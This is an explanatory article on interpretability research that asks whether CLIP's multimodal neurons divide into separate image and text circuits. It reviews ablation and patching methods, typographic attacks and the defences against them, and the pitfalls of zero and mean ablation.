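# Testing whether a neural network's concept detector splits into separate image and text circuits

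## What does it mean for a concept's circuit to have an image part and a text part

An artificial neural network consists of units called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. In networks that process images, some neurons' activations rise when the image contains one particular thing, such as a dog's head or a wheel.

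CLIP is a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) reported that some of its neurons respond to a photograph of a subject, a drawing of it and an image of its written name. They called these multimodal neurons. One example is a "Spider-Man" neuron, which responds to a spider, to the word "spider" in an image and to the comic-book hero.

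Whether such a network handles the picture and the word with separate parts or a single shared one depends on what one means by "text" and how strictly one defines "separate". The running example in this section is a neuron that detects hearts, responding to both the drawn symbol ♥ and the word "heart". Goh and colleagues labeled one CLIP neuron "heart" (it contributes, along with a soft smile, to how CLIP represents feeling intimate), but the wiring and numbers given for the heart neuron below are hypothetical.

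### Features, circuits and interventions

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). There, a feature is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons that stands for one property of the input. The simplest case is a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. The heart neuron's circuit might include detectors for curves, for two lobes that meet in a point, and for letters, along with the weights through which these detectors excite or inhibit the heart neuron.

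Other researchers use "circuit" more loosely. *Zoom In* dealt with neurons, but many current networks are transformers, which also contain attention heads, components that move information from one position in the input to another. *Dyslexify* (2025), which presents a defence for CLIP against misleading words in images, defines a circuit as any subset of the attention heads. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a minimal set of interconnected components, each an attention head or a neuron at a specific position in the input. A reader can learn from a list of heads where something happens, but little about how. A subcircuit is a part of a circuit that supposedly has its own function, such as detecting the written form of a concept.

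Researchers find out which components matter by intervening on them. Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero in *Dyslexify*. One could set the letter detectors to zero, present the word "heart" and check whether the heart neuron still responds. Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. One would run the network on a drawn heart, store one component's activation, then insert it while running the network on a drawn star. If the heart neuron now fires, that component carried enough of the difference between the two drawings to activate it. The two techniques can be combined. When Nikankin and colleagues test a circuit, they overwrite everything outside it with activations from a prompt that has a different answer. They then measure the share of the model's preference for the right answer that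 remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness.

The model for a split circuit is older than CLIP. Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that has to tell apart about a hundred kinds of dog, and traced the neurons that handle dog heads. Over three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Each pathway inhibits the other, which sharpens the contrast. Later neurons respond to a head in either pose. Olah and colleagues named this pattern "unioning over cases". It surprised them because the network could have ignored pose more crudely, with a neuron that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

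The hypothesis about the heart neuron has the same structure, with "drawn" and "written" pathways in place of "left" and "right" ones. The analogy is imperfect because a left-facing head is the mirror image of a right-facing one, with the same eyes and fur, whereas ♥ and the letters of "heart" have no such resemblance. The dog-head circuit is also less cleanly divided than the diagram suggests. Olah and colleagues note that parts of heads influence the late detectors by more direct routes that bypass both pathways. They based their account largely on reading the weights and planned to test it by editing them, but *Zoom In* reports no such test.

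### What counts as text

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns an image into an embedding (a list of numbers that summarises it), and a text encoder, which does the same for a caption. Training makes the embeddings of matching images and captions more similar. The two embeddings are combined only at the end, by a dot product (multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results) that gives a score for the match.

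Goh and colleagues studied neurons in the image encoder, which never processes captions. When they write that a neuron responds to text, they mean rendered text, meaning words that appear as pixels in an image. For the heart neuron, the word "heart" is a pattern of dark strokes on a light background.

CLIP processes captions in a text encoder that is a separate network from its image encoder, so an image part and a text part exist by design and nobody needs an experiment to find them. One can still ask whether the two encoders' embeddings agree. Goh and colleagues regard this agreement as another form of multimodality, but a less interesting one, because CLIP is trained to produce it.

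The question matters more for vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The three that Nikankin and colleagues examined (Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B) share a design. An image encoder converts patches of the image into vectors, an adapter may translate those vectors into the format that a language model uses for words, and a language decoder processes them together with the words of the prompt. The word "heart" in a prompt arrives as text tokens from the model's vocabulary, not as pixels. The same decoder components could therefore process both pictures and words, but whether they do is an open empirical question. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that neurons in a transformer pretrained only on text respond to image content, and that modulating them can remove concepts from the captions it produces.

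A result about one of these kinds of text does not carry over to another, and the kinds are easy to confuse within a single experiment. In Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic task, the text version is a typed sum such as "56 + 14", and the image version is the same sum written on a white background. The arithmetic task therefore compares token text with rendered text, and its images show no objects. Their counting task instead compares an image of objects with a typed list of object names.

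CLIP's image encoder receives only pixels, so it has only one modality if modality means the form in which an input reaches the network. The label "multimodal" comes from neuroscience, where a neuron in a human brain responded to photographs of Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name, all presented visually. For this encoder, the "image part" and "text part" of a concept's circuit can only mean the parts that handle pictures of the concept and its written form, respectively.

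The dollar sign is hard to classify as writing or a picture, because it is on every keyboard but cartoonists also draw it on bags of money. OpenAI describes a finance neuron in CLIP, number 1330, that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". According to Goh and colleagues, the piggy-bank neuron also responds to "price" and "cheap". When they laid dollar signs over ordinary photographs, changing about 7% of the pixels, CLIP classified 36.4% of the photographs as piggy banks. If somebody ablated the supposed text components and the response to "$" survived, we still wouldn't know whether those components were never needed for writing or whether CLIP's encoder handles "$" the way it handles a drawing.

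In a vision-language model, whether an input counts as text or image depends on how it enters the model. A typed "$" enters as a text token, while the same sign on a photographed price tag enters as pixels. CLIP's image encoder receives only pixels, so the experimenter has to judge which inputs count as text and which as images. The word "price" and a photograph of a piggy bank make a much better test pair than the "$" sign, which could count as either. The heart symbol is also ambiguous because fonts contain it, so a careful test of the heart neuron would use something no font contains, such as a heart-shaped cake.

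### Four claims of rising strength

Someone who reports that the heart neuron's circuit has an image part and a text part could be claiming any of the following.

1. Some components respond to one modality only.
2. The two modalities use different components.
3. One can disable each set of components without harming the other modality.
4. The two sets compute different things.

For rendered text, "pictured form" and "written form" replace the two modalities in these claims. Each claim is stronger than the one above it and doesn't follow from it.

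A few components that respond only to images or only to text are weak evidence that a circuit splits in two. Suppose the heart circuit has 100 components, of which 5 respond only to drawings, 5 only to words and 90 to both. Drawings and words then each use 95 components and share 90 of them. The intersection over union, which is the number of shared components divided by the number found in either circuit, is 0.9. A component can also respond to an input without later parts of the network using that response.

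Even if the image and text circuits have no components in common, it may not be possible to disable each one separately. Suppose a heart neuron adds a picture signal to a word signal, subtracts 5, and outputs zero if the result is negative. The picture signal is 4 for a drawn heart and 0 otherwise. The word signal is 9 for "heart" and 5 otherwise, even when the input contains no writing. The neuron then gives 4 for the drawing, 4 for the word, and 0 for a drawn star or the word "chair". A search that compares a drawn heart with a drawn star will find only the picture components, because nothing else changes between the two inputs. (Nikankin and colleagues' importance score, for example, is zero for any component whose activation is the same on both prompts.) A search that compares "heart" with "chair" will find only the word components. The two sets don't overlap, but setting the word components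 to zero also stops the neuron from responding to drawn hearts, since 4 minus 5 is below zero. Setting the picture components to zero leaves the response to the word at 4.

In trained networks, too, selective responses don't guarantee separate functions. Neuroscientists test for separate functions by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to A harms only task 1 and damage to B harms only task 2. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and compared two that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks whose neurons used the tanh function, 30% of the neurons were specialised for one of the two tasks, as judged by their activity. Yet ablating neurons by specialisation gave a double-dissociation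 score of 0.00, because the collateral damage swamped the selective effect. In networks that used softplus instead, 74% were specialised and the score was 0.59. The experiment used no pictures or words, so it bears on whether selective responses imply separate functions, but not on how a network detects hearts.

Ablating neurons one by one can also miss a split that exists. In the same tanh networks, the score rose to 0.37 when Saha and colleagues rotated the space of activations before ablating, and to 0.47 when they used a looser linear transformation. For example, suppose one neuron carries the picture signal plus the word signal, and its neighbour carries the picture signal minus the word signal. Both neurons respond to both forms, so sorting the neurons into groups can't separate the two signals. But adding the two activations gives twice the picture signal, and subtracting the second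 from the first gives twice the word signal.

Recent work on CLIP gives a partial example of disabling the processing of rendered text separately. CLIP is prone to typographic attacks, in which a word in an image overrides what the image shows, so that it labels a cat with "Goose" written across it as a goose. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified attention heads in five CLIP image encoders that deal mostly with rendered text, and cut them off from the image patches. On one set of attack images, average accuracy at naming the object rose from 45.6% to 82.4%. On clean images it fell from 81.5% to 80.5%, or to 81.1% with another way of choosing the heads, though the worst-hit encoder lost 2.9 points. CLIP can therefore still recognize objects fairly well without the text heads, but a double dissociation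 would also require disabling the object heads and finding that CLIP can still tell written words apart, which the study did not test. Liu and colleagues also leave heads with middling scores unassigned, and the text heads they identify handle rendered text in general, so the result does not show how any one concept's circuit divides.

Two sets of components that can be disabled separately may still compute the same thing. If knocking out the left-facing dog-head pathway left the right-facing one unharmed, the two would still do the same job in mirror image. Experiments on vision-language models have also found different components with similar functions. Nikankin and colleagues found that the circuits for the image version and the token-text version of a task share on average only 18% of their components. Yet the circuits stayed about as faithful when the researchers exchanged the subcircuits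 that process the question, or those that produce the answer. Exchanging the subcircuits that process the image or the typed data made them much less faithful. The researchers did not test whether each circuit can be disabled separately, but their result shows that a difference in components does not imply a difference in computation.

Whether the two parts perform different computations also depends on how finely one describes them. One part of the heart circuit might compare curves with a stored outline, and the other might compare letter shapes with a stored spelling. One could describe this as the same operation with two templates, or as seeing in one case and reading in the other. I don't expect argument to settle which description is right, so anyone claiming that the computations differ needs to name errors that one part makes and the other does not.

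### Rival accounts of one neuron

At least three explanations could fit a neuron that responds to both ♥ and the word "heart". In the first, the network builds a complete image detector and a complete text detector and joins them late, as in the dog-head circuit. In *clip enrichment circuits*, Hough, Liu and Ryan conjectured that CLIP's Trump neuron combines a text detector for Trump with an image detector for Trump in this way.

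On another account, there is one shared detector with two input routes. The drawing and the word both activate some common code for heart-related content, and detection happens on that code. This is hard to distinguish from a late join because both accounts involve separate early processing and a single final neuron. ♥ and five letters are not expected to excite the same edge detectors in the same places, so a double dissociation in the early layers fits either account. The accounts differ in what they predict for the middle layers. If the join is late, components that respond to the idea of a heart in only one form should persist almost up to the final neuron. If the detector is shared, there should be a middle layer from which damage impairs detection of both forms together.

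The remaining possibility is that the neuron mixes unrelated things. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic and describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They suspect that networks do this to save space. InceptionV1, for example, has a clean car detector in one layer and then spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs, which they call superposition. Goh and colleagues classed 18% of a sample of 50 CLIP neurons as polysemantic. Some CLIP neurons mix things that are similar only in spelling, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

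A heart neuron could be a mixture of that sort, combining a detector for the letters h-e-a-r with a detector for red, rounded shapes. Comparing its responses to related words would reveal this. A neuron for the concept should respond more to "love" or "valentine" than to "hearth", and a neuron for the spelling should do the opposite.

An accidental mixture may also split more cleanly than a real concept, because its two halves need not have anything in common. Hough and colleagues found a CLIP unit that combines the word "you" with bloody wounds, and they could trace the two to different inputs of the same final unit. This unit separates well into parts, even though the parts don't belong to a single concept.

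## What did the first studies of CLIP neurons show?

In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues described the Halle Berry neuron, which they recorded using electrodes deep in the brains of epilepsy patients. Quiroga later called such neurons concept cells. Goh and colleagues framed their paper around the similarity between these cells and CLIP's neurons, but they were wary of using the same term because it could lead people to overinterpret the neurons. They prefer to think of CLIP's Spider-Man neuron as a topic detector that also fires, more weakly, for things that often appear with the topic.

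Most of the evidence from the first studies concerns what makes a neuron fire. Hough, Liu and Ryan asked what feeds into it. Their case for a two-part "Trump" neuron is weak as it stands, but it suggests a proper test.

### Finding the neurons

Goh and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder, mostly in a mid-sized model called RN50-x4. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image. They use "neuron" to mean one channel, which is the output of one filter at every position.

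For each neuron, Goh and colleagues gathered the photographs that activated it most, an image synthesised to activate it strongly, and the English words that activated it most when drawn as images. They found the original Spider-Man neuron by looking at the photographs. They judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons to be interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%).

The images that activate a neuron most strongly can give a misleading picture of what it responds to, so for a few neurons the team also sampled images across the whole range of activation. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing the activations. For the Trump neuron, the person sorted about 650 images. Of those that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% had to do with Donald Trump. His associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it less. A neuron for East Africa responded most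 strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium activations, which are far more common, mostly tracked people's ethnicity.

These plots show what fraction of the images that strongly activate a neuron are related to its concept. They don't show how many related images the neuron misses, such as how many images of the written name "Trump" fail to activate the Trump neuron.

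The same layer also contains neurons that respond to spelling. One detects "-ing", and its response weakens roughly with the number of letters that would have to change to produce "-ing". Goh and colleagues suspect that such neurons help CLIP represent words it can't fully read. So at least some components specific to written form are still present at the end of the encoder, which is the weakest of the four claims set out above. Not every concept has its own neuron. OpenAI reported that CLIP often recognises photographs of San Francisco, but the team found no San Francisco neuron.

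### Drawing one facet at a time

Researchers usually synthesise an image for a neuron by starting from some image and adjusting its pixels until the neuron's activation is high. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune pointed out in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that such techniques assume each neuron detects only one type of feature. For a neuron that responds to both faces and words, the procedure tends to produce a jumble of the two or an image of only one.

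Goh and colleagues got around this by steering the image towards a theme, such as text or faces. They collected images of the theme and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell them from ordinary photographs using the activations of the network's lower layers. They then looked for the image x that maximises

f(g(x)) + wᵀ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) )

Here g turns the image into the lower-layer activations, f turns those into the neuron's activation, and w holds the probe's weights. The first term is the ordinary objective. In the second, ∇f measures how a small increase in each lower-layer activation would affect the neuron. Multiplying ∇f entry by entry (⊙) with the activations estimates how much each one contributes. Weighting these contributions by w rewards those that resemble the theme. Goh and colleagues found that a simpler version, which rewards any text-like activation whether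 or not it affects the neuron, gave much worse pictures.

With the text theme the procedure produces letters, and with the face theme it produces a face. The experimenter picks the theme beforehand, and the probe pulls the image towards it. The letters show that text-like activations in lower layers can drive the neuron. This could also happen if text and images shared a single detector, so the results don't establish that the neuron's circuit has separate text and image parts.

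### Objects with the wrong label

If a written name activates the same neuron as the object it names, adding that name to a picture of something else should be able to make CLIP misclassify the picture. Goh and colleagues first tried these typographic attacks with handwritten labels on household items. They then automated the attacks by printing a word at eight fixed places on 1,000 validation photographs from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images. CLIP classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly without the added words. It classified 95.4% as waste containers when the word was "trash", 62.2% as great white sharks when it was "shark", and 46.5% as Siamese cats when it was "meow". Each word altered about 8% of the pixels.

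The classifier behind these figures was a linear probe on the image encoder's activations. CLIP's caption encoder played no part in the result, so the confusion is inside the image encoder. "Meow" names no ImageNet class, so its link with cats has to come from an association that CLIP learned.

Goh and colleagues compare these errors to the Stroop effect, in which people take longer to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour. CLIP can't take more time over such images, and its error rate on them is very high.

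The typographic attacks don't show whether CLIP processes objects and written words through separate circuits that join late or through a shared detector. Under either arrangement, the model follows the label whenever the writing influences its answer more than the object does.

### Enrichment circuits

Hough, Liu and Ryan worked on CLIP-RN50, a smaller model than RN50-x4, whose weights were not yet public. Both are residual networks. In such a network the layers come in blocks, and each block adds two things together: its own input, which a skip connection carries past the filters unchanged, and whatever the filters compute from that input. A function called ReLU then sets negative sums to zero. For one channel of the last layer, the output is

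y = ReLU(r + c)

where r comes over the skip connection and c comes from the convolutional branch. An enrichment circuit, in the loose definition that Hough and colleagues offered, is one in which a unit (their word for a channel) gets one facet or modality from r and another from c.

To find candidate units for a word, the researchers drew the word as an image, ran CLIP on it and averaged each channel over all positions. For "Trump", this first gave them a unit that responds to writing in general, so they subtracted the activations for the meaningless string "eeeeee" and looked at what was left. They later applied their tools to the 10,000 most common English words, listing the top unit for each word and the top word for each unit.

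Some baseline has to be subtracted from the raw activations. Goh and colleagues found that the raw activations for the words "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a cosine similarity of about 0.98, because all their word images showed black letters on a white background. They corrected for this by subtracting the average over 10,000 words. A single string, such as a row of e's, is a cruder baseline. Subtracting it removes what "Trump" shares with the row of e's, but leaves whatever else distinguishes ordinary words from that row, such as their variety of letter shapes.

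Hough and colleagues traced the units backwards using expanded weights, which give a matrix of connection strengths between two units in any two layers. They ranked connections by the size of the matrix and used its mean to tell excitation from inhibition. The weights measure how strongly one unit could drive another, but not whether it does so for a given picture.

Their clearest case is the "you" and bloody-wound unit. The skip connection brings in a unit that detects "you", and the convolutional branch brings in one that mostly detects wounds. They synthesised an image for the final unit and calculated the skip connection's share on it, r / (r + c), which was 99.66%. This unit was easy to separate into its two parts, which prompted their conjecture about the Trump unit, but they did not report separating the Trump unit.

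The messier "cap" unit responds to pictures of hats and the written words "cap" and "caps", but also to "famous", "savage" and a vulgar word. Its skip connection carries the response to ordinary hats, while its convolutional branch responds to trucks and swear words, and to a lesser extent to hats. Hough and colleagues traced the hat side further back and found that detectors for domes and clothes racks excite it, while detectors for sombreros and boots inhibit it. On the truck side, they found that units for skateboarders and cruise ships are excitatory, but they could not interpret one of the strongest inhibitory inputs.

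Hough and colleagues then measured how much of the input to each channel in the last block came through the skip connection. For about 86% of the channels, the skip connection supplied over 90% of the input on the synthesised image. Results for the previous block were similar. They concluded that enrichment circuits are the exception, and that most of the representation has already settled by this depth. They were unsure how far to trust synthesised images for this measurement and proposed repeating it on the 100 photographs that activate each unit most.

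### Do the two addends line up with picture and word?

Every channel in the last layer is a sum of r and c, including channels that have nothing to do with writing. Because this is a general property of residual networks, finding two addends doesn't show that the detectors for hearts or presidents split into image and text circuits. That would require showing that one addend carries the written form and the other the pictured form.

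Hough and colleagues describe two further channels in which the skip connection and the convolutional branch respond to different kinds of picture. In one, the skip connection responds to American football and the branch to babies, and the final unit responds mostly to babies and somewhat to football. In the other, the skip connection responds to daisies and the branch to monarch butterflies, but the branch supplies only 2% of the input and butterflies don't appear in the final unit's top images. Addends often seem to differ in content, so a unit whose addends are a word and a picture is not very surprising.

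The 99.66% figure adds little because most of the images synthesised for that unit, and all the photographs that activate it most, show "you". The addend that detects "you" was bound to dominate on those inputs. Hough and colleagues don't give c's share on pictures of wounds, which would be more informative. Wounds may hardly activate the final unit, in which case it is just a detector for "you". A share is also an awkward measure here because c can be negative, while r can't, having already passed through a ReLU. If a branch works by suppressing the wrong inputs, its share wouldn't reflect that.

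The "cap" unit fits a split between image and text even less well. Hats come through both the skip connection and the convolutional branch, while swear words come through the convolutional branch along with trucks. In the "you" unit, writing comes through the skip connection, so neither route is reserved for text.

The 86% figure, if accurate, is the most damaging. If a unit responds to both the picture and the name of something, and gets nearly all its input over the skip connection, then r already contains both forms, and the last addition can't be where they are first combined. One could repeat the test one block earlier, since r is itself the ReLU of an earlier sum, but then the location of the split depends on which addition one examines.

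### The missing test

A test has to vary the form of the input and watch both addends. Let w₁ … wₙ be images of a concept's name, and p₁ … pₙ pictures of the concept, paired so that the unit's response rises by the same amount for both members of a pair. Each image also needs a control in the same format, such as another word in the same font or another object against the same background. Write Δr(x) for the amount by which r is higher on image x than on its control, averaged over positions, and Δc(x) for the same difference in c. The interaction between branch and modality (here, written or pictured form) is

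I = mean over i of { [Δr(wᵢ) − Δr(pᵢ)] − [Δc(wᵢ) − Δc(pᵢ)] }

A heart unit's response might rise by 8 for both the word and the picture. If the word arrives entirely through r and the picture entirely through c, then I = (8 − 0) − (0 − 8) = 16. If the roles are reversed, I is −16. If r supplies 6 and c supplies 2 for both forms, I is 0, even though the unit still has two addends and the trace through the weights might suggest separate circuits just as strongly. It matters that the word and picture raise the response equally, because a unit that responds only to words could also produce a large I. For the "you" unit, there may be no picture of a wound that raises the response as much as the word does, which would itself be informative.

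Next comes ablation of each branch. With x₀ as the control for x, one computes

without the skip connection: ReLU( r(x₀) + c(x) )

without the convolutional branch: ReLU( r(x) + c(x₀) )

If the word arrives through r, cutting r should remove the unit's response to the word but not to the picture, and cutting c should do the opposite. Once r and c have been recorded, the unit's own response to these cuts can be calculated from them. The experiment is useful for testing whether CLIP's final embedding still matches a heart-shaped cake, or the rendered word "heart", with the right caption. The cut to r has to be made at the skip connection itself. Silencing the earlier channel would change both r and c, because the convolutional branch also takes that channel as an input.

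Hough and colleagues did not ablate either branch. Even a perfect result would show a division only at the last addition, and the two forms might still share most of their processing before that.

### Taking reading out of the embedding

Later researchers did intervene, but they targeted the model's general ability to read text in images, and they used vision transformers rather than the residual networks above. We therefore can't use their results to determine how the "Trump" or "cap" unit works.

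In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) first tested how closely CLIP's image encoder associates a picture with its written name. They used the encoder to match photographs to images of written class names. The correct name ranked first for 10.6% of ImageNet photographs and 15.6% of photographs of places. These rates were well above chance, which is below 0.3%, but well below the 57% and 37% reached with captions instead of images of the names.

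Another experiment tested whether CLIP can read strings that aren't real words. CLIP had to match an image of a string to the same string among 20,000 candidates passed through the caption encoder. It matched 76% of real words and 62% of random letter strings correctly, so a good part of its reading doesn't depend on meaning.

Materzyńska and colleagues then looked for directions in CLIP's embedding space that encode only written text. They trained a matrix to project the 512-dimensional embeddings into a smaller space, with a penalty that kept the matrix close to orthogonal so that it would select directions without distorting them. They used ImageNet photographs, their labels, images of words (half of them nonsense), and photographs with such words printed on them. They trained a "forget to spell" projection to match photographs to their labels regardless of any printed words, and to avoid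 matching images of words to their spelling. A "learn to spell" projection had roughly the opposite goals.

| | Naming ImageNet photographs | Reading real words | Reading nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 56.7% | 76.3% | 61.9% |
| Forget to spell (256 dimensions) | 50.4% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Learn to spell (64 dimensions) | 0.2% | 91.9% | 88.2% |

This looks like the double dissociation that later work on attention heads lacks. One projection nearly eliminates reading but keeps most of recognition, and the other does the reverse. The first projection also raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs of objects with misleading handwritten labels, though it lowered ordinary recognition by about six points.

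But Materzyńska and colleagues trained the projections to produce this pattern and applied them to the network's final embedding. The result shows that a linear map can separate the two kinds of information there. A network that processed both in a single circuit could still produce a separable embedding, so testing a claim about circuits requires intervening earlier in the network.

### The heads that carry written words

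A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and adds an extra vector, the class token. Attention heads in each layer move information from the patches to this token, which becomes the image's embedding. *Dyslexify* traces how information about written words in an image reaches the class token in five CLIP models of increasing size.

The researchers printed a wrong class name on each photograph and trained linear probes on the class token at every layer, one probe for the object and one for the word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half until the word probe was over 99% accurate. In the smallest model, this rise came just after the layers with attention heads that attend mostly to image patches containing text.

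They scored every head by how much of its attention to image patches fell on patches containing text, then tested the heads from highest score to lowest. They added a head to the circuit if ablating it made the model more robust to misleading words. Ablating a head set only its output to the class token to zero. They stopped once accuracy on clean photographs had dropped by a full point, or after ten heads in a row had failed to improve robustness. The circuits are small, ranging from 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model to 29 of 288 in the second smallest.

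Accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points on photographs with printed labels. It fell by less than one point on clean ImageNet photographs, but the stopping rule guaranteed a limit close to that. Datasets that weren't used in the search provide better evidence. Losses on those were also mostly below one point, and the largest was 1.7 points, on types of aircraft. Reading accuracy fell much more, by 8 to 30 points on a benchmark of cropped words, depending on the model and the size of the word list.

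A graded intervention supports the same conclusion. The researchers kept the heads but shifted their attention in steps from the patches to the class token itself. The more attention they shifted, the less the printed word influenced the answer.

However, some of the printed words' influence must reach the class token through heads outside the circuits. After ablation, the largest model could still name 54% of the cropped words from the shorter list. Finding the printed words with a text detector and blurring them also beat ablation in all five models, by 1.7 to 10.8 points.

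Liu and colleagues chose their heads differently, and their average accuracy was 18.7 points higher than that of the *Dyslexify* method, which they reran on the same attack images. As a control, they also suppressed twenty random sets of late heads in each model. The average effect on photographs with added words ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, but the best random sets gained 12 to 17 points. In the largest model, the chosen heads beat the best random set by only 0.2 points. A gain in robustness is therefore weak evidence that someone has found the reading heads. The loss in ordinary recognition better distinguishes the chosen heads from random ones, since random sets lost 4 to 12 points on average and the chosen heads lost at most 3.3.

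The interventions compare as follows for the smallest model in each study. The attack images come from nearly the same set of objects with handwritten notes, but the studies use different protocols, so their starting points also differ.

| Intervention | Accuracy on attack images | Ordinary recognition | Reading rendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-to-spell projection (Materzyńska and colleagues) | 49.4% → 77.2% | 56.7% → 50.4% | 76.3% → 1.4% |
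| Zeroing 8 heads (*Dyslexify*) | 53.9% → 85.0% | 74.4% → 75.0% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| Redirecting attention in selected heads (Liu and colleagues) | 46.2% → 86.2% | 74.8% → 74.4% | not measured |

The empty cell means that reading was not measured, so we know that misleading words no longer affect CLIP's answer, but not how much of its ability to read was lost. Liu and colleagues leave that question to future work.

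The researchers measured how specifically the heads respond to writing by replacing the words with scrambled letter shapes and scoring the heads again. The ranking hardly changed in the smallest model (a rank correlation of 0.98) and changed moderately in a larger one (0.79). The heads seem to respond to the look of script, whether or not it spells anything. In the smallest model, even a blank border around the picture identified the important heads almost as well as words did, so some of its "text heads" may just be attending to the margins, where the researchers had put the text.

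Directions within a head can be more selective. Liu and colleagues used a sparse dictionary, a tool discussed later, to extract features and tested them on images with 100 different words. For 69% of the text-responsive features in one layer of the smallest model, the same word appeared on at least half of the ten images that activated the feature most strongly. A detector for the written word "heart" may well be among such features. Neither study traces such a feature through the rest of the network to see whether it joins a detector for pictures of hearts.

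The heads are also harder to identify outside CLIP. Liu and colleagues repeated their procedure on the image encoders of three families of vision-language models, still with words rendered in images. On Gemma 3, random heads did about as well as the chosen ones except on the hardest questions. On InternVL3.5, suppressing the chosen heads changed almost nothing, and two training runs of the selection method produced different selections of heads in the deepest layers. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that InternVL has no localised reading circuit.

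## What can removing parts of a network prove?

The null result in InternVL3.5 doesn't prove that the model has no localised reading circuit, since other heads may have compensated for the removed ones. A large effect can also be misleading, because the value a researcher substitutes for a component's output can itself disrupt the network.

### What goes in the component's place

Ablating a component requires a value to replace its activation, and Li and Janson (2024) describe the usual choices in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on a randomly drawn input. Counterfactual ablation uses its activation on a matched input that resembles the original but lacks the information the task needs. This method is a form of activation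 patching, which the next section covers.

Each ablation method depends on an assumption. Zero ablation is appropriate only if an output of zero means the component has detected nothing. Mean and resample ablation require a suitable reference set. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that they remove only the information that varies across that set. If every reference image shows a word, a component that signals the presence of writing will still signal it after mean ablation. Counterfactual ablation requires a pair of inputs that differ only in the respect being tested. Such pairs are easy to make for simple tasks but hard to make for general ones.

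The hypothetical heart neuron from the first section shows how much the result depends on this choice. Its output is the picture signal (4 for a drawn heart, otherwise 0) plus the word signal (9 for the rendered word "heart", otherwise 5) minus 5, with any negative total set to zero. Suppose half the images in the reference set show the word "heart", and a researcher removes the word signal.

| Replacement for the word signal | Drawn heart | Word "heart" | Drawn star |
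|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact neuron) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean (7) | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Resample (9 or 5) | 8 or 4 | 4 or 0 | 4 or 0 |
| Counterfactual (5, from the word "chair") | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing the word components suggests that the neuron needs them to detect drawn hearts, while counterfactual ablation suggests that it doesn't. Both results are arithmetically correct, because the neuron relies on the constant 5 that those components supply but not on which word is present. The counterfactual row is the better test of whether reading contributes to the recognition of drawn hearts. Replacing the components' outputs with their mean is no safer than zeroing them here, because it makes the neuron respond a little to a star.

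### When the replacement does the damage

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which ablation hurts a model, and only the first, deletion, shows what the ablated component was for. Deletion removes information that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts information that was never there, so the model treats the input as a different one or ends up in a state that never occurred in training.

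Optimal ablation estimates how much of the damage comes from spoofing by replacing the component with the constant that hurts the model least. This constant carries no more information about the input than zero does, so any extra loss under zero ablation must come from spoofing. One test used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of the loss under resampling and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. Most of the loss measured by these three standard methods was therefore an artefact. Counterfactual ablation did much better, since the loss under optimal ablation was 89% of the loss under counterfactual ablation.

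Setting part of a network to zero can greatly overstate how much the network depends on the information in that part. Some vision transformers have registers, which are extra vectors that correspond to no patch of the image and take up global information. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, set the registers to zero in DINOv3, a model trained without labels. Classification accuracy fell from 62.0% to 25.4%, and accuracy at marking out objects fell by 30.9 points. But when they replaced the registers with their averages, with random noise of the same mean and variance, or with registers from other images, no score moved by more than about a point. The later layers needed input that resembled a register, but not the specific contents of the original registers.

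Mean ablation can still detect dependence. When Parodi and colleagues replaced the class token with its average value, classification accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for a thousand classes. The DINOv3 result is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the replacements hardly changed the image features, whose cosine similarity with the originals stayed at or above 0.998. In DINOv2 with registers, the similarity dropped to about 0.95, and accuracy held up just as well.

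*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that zeroing the channels of convolutional image networks did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. A plausible reason is that a channel behind a ReLU often outputs zero anyway. The multimodal neurons in CLIP's residual networks are also channels behind a ReLU. Attention heads have no such default value, which makes the zero ablations in *Dyslexify* somewhat harder to interpret.

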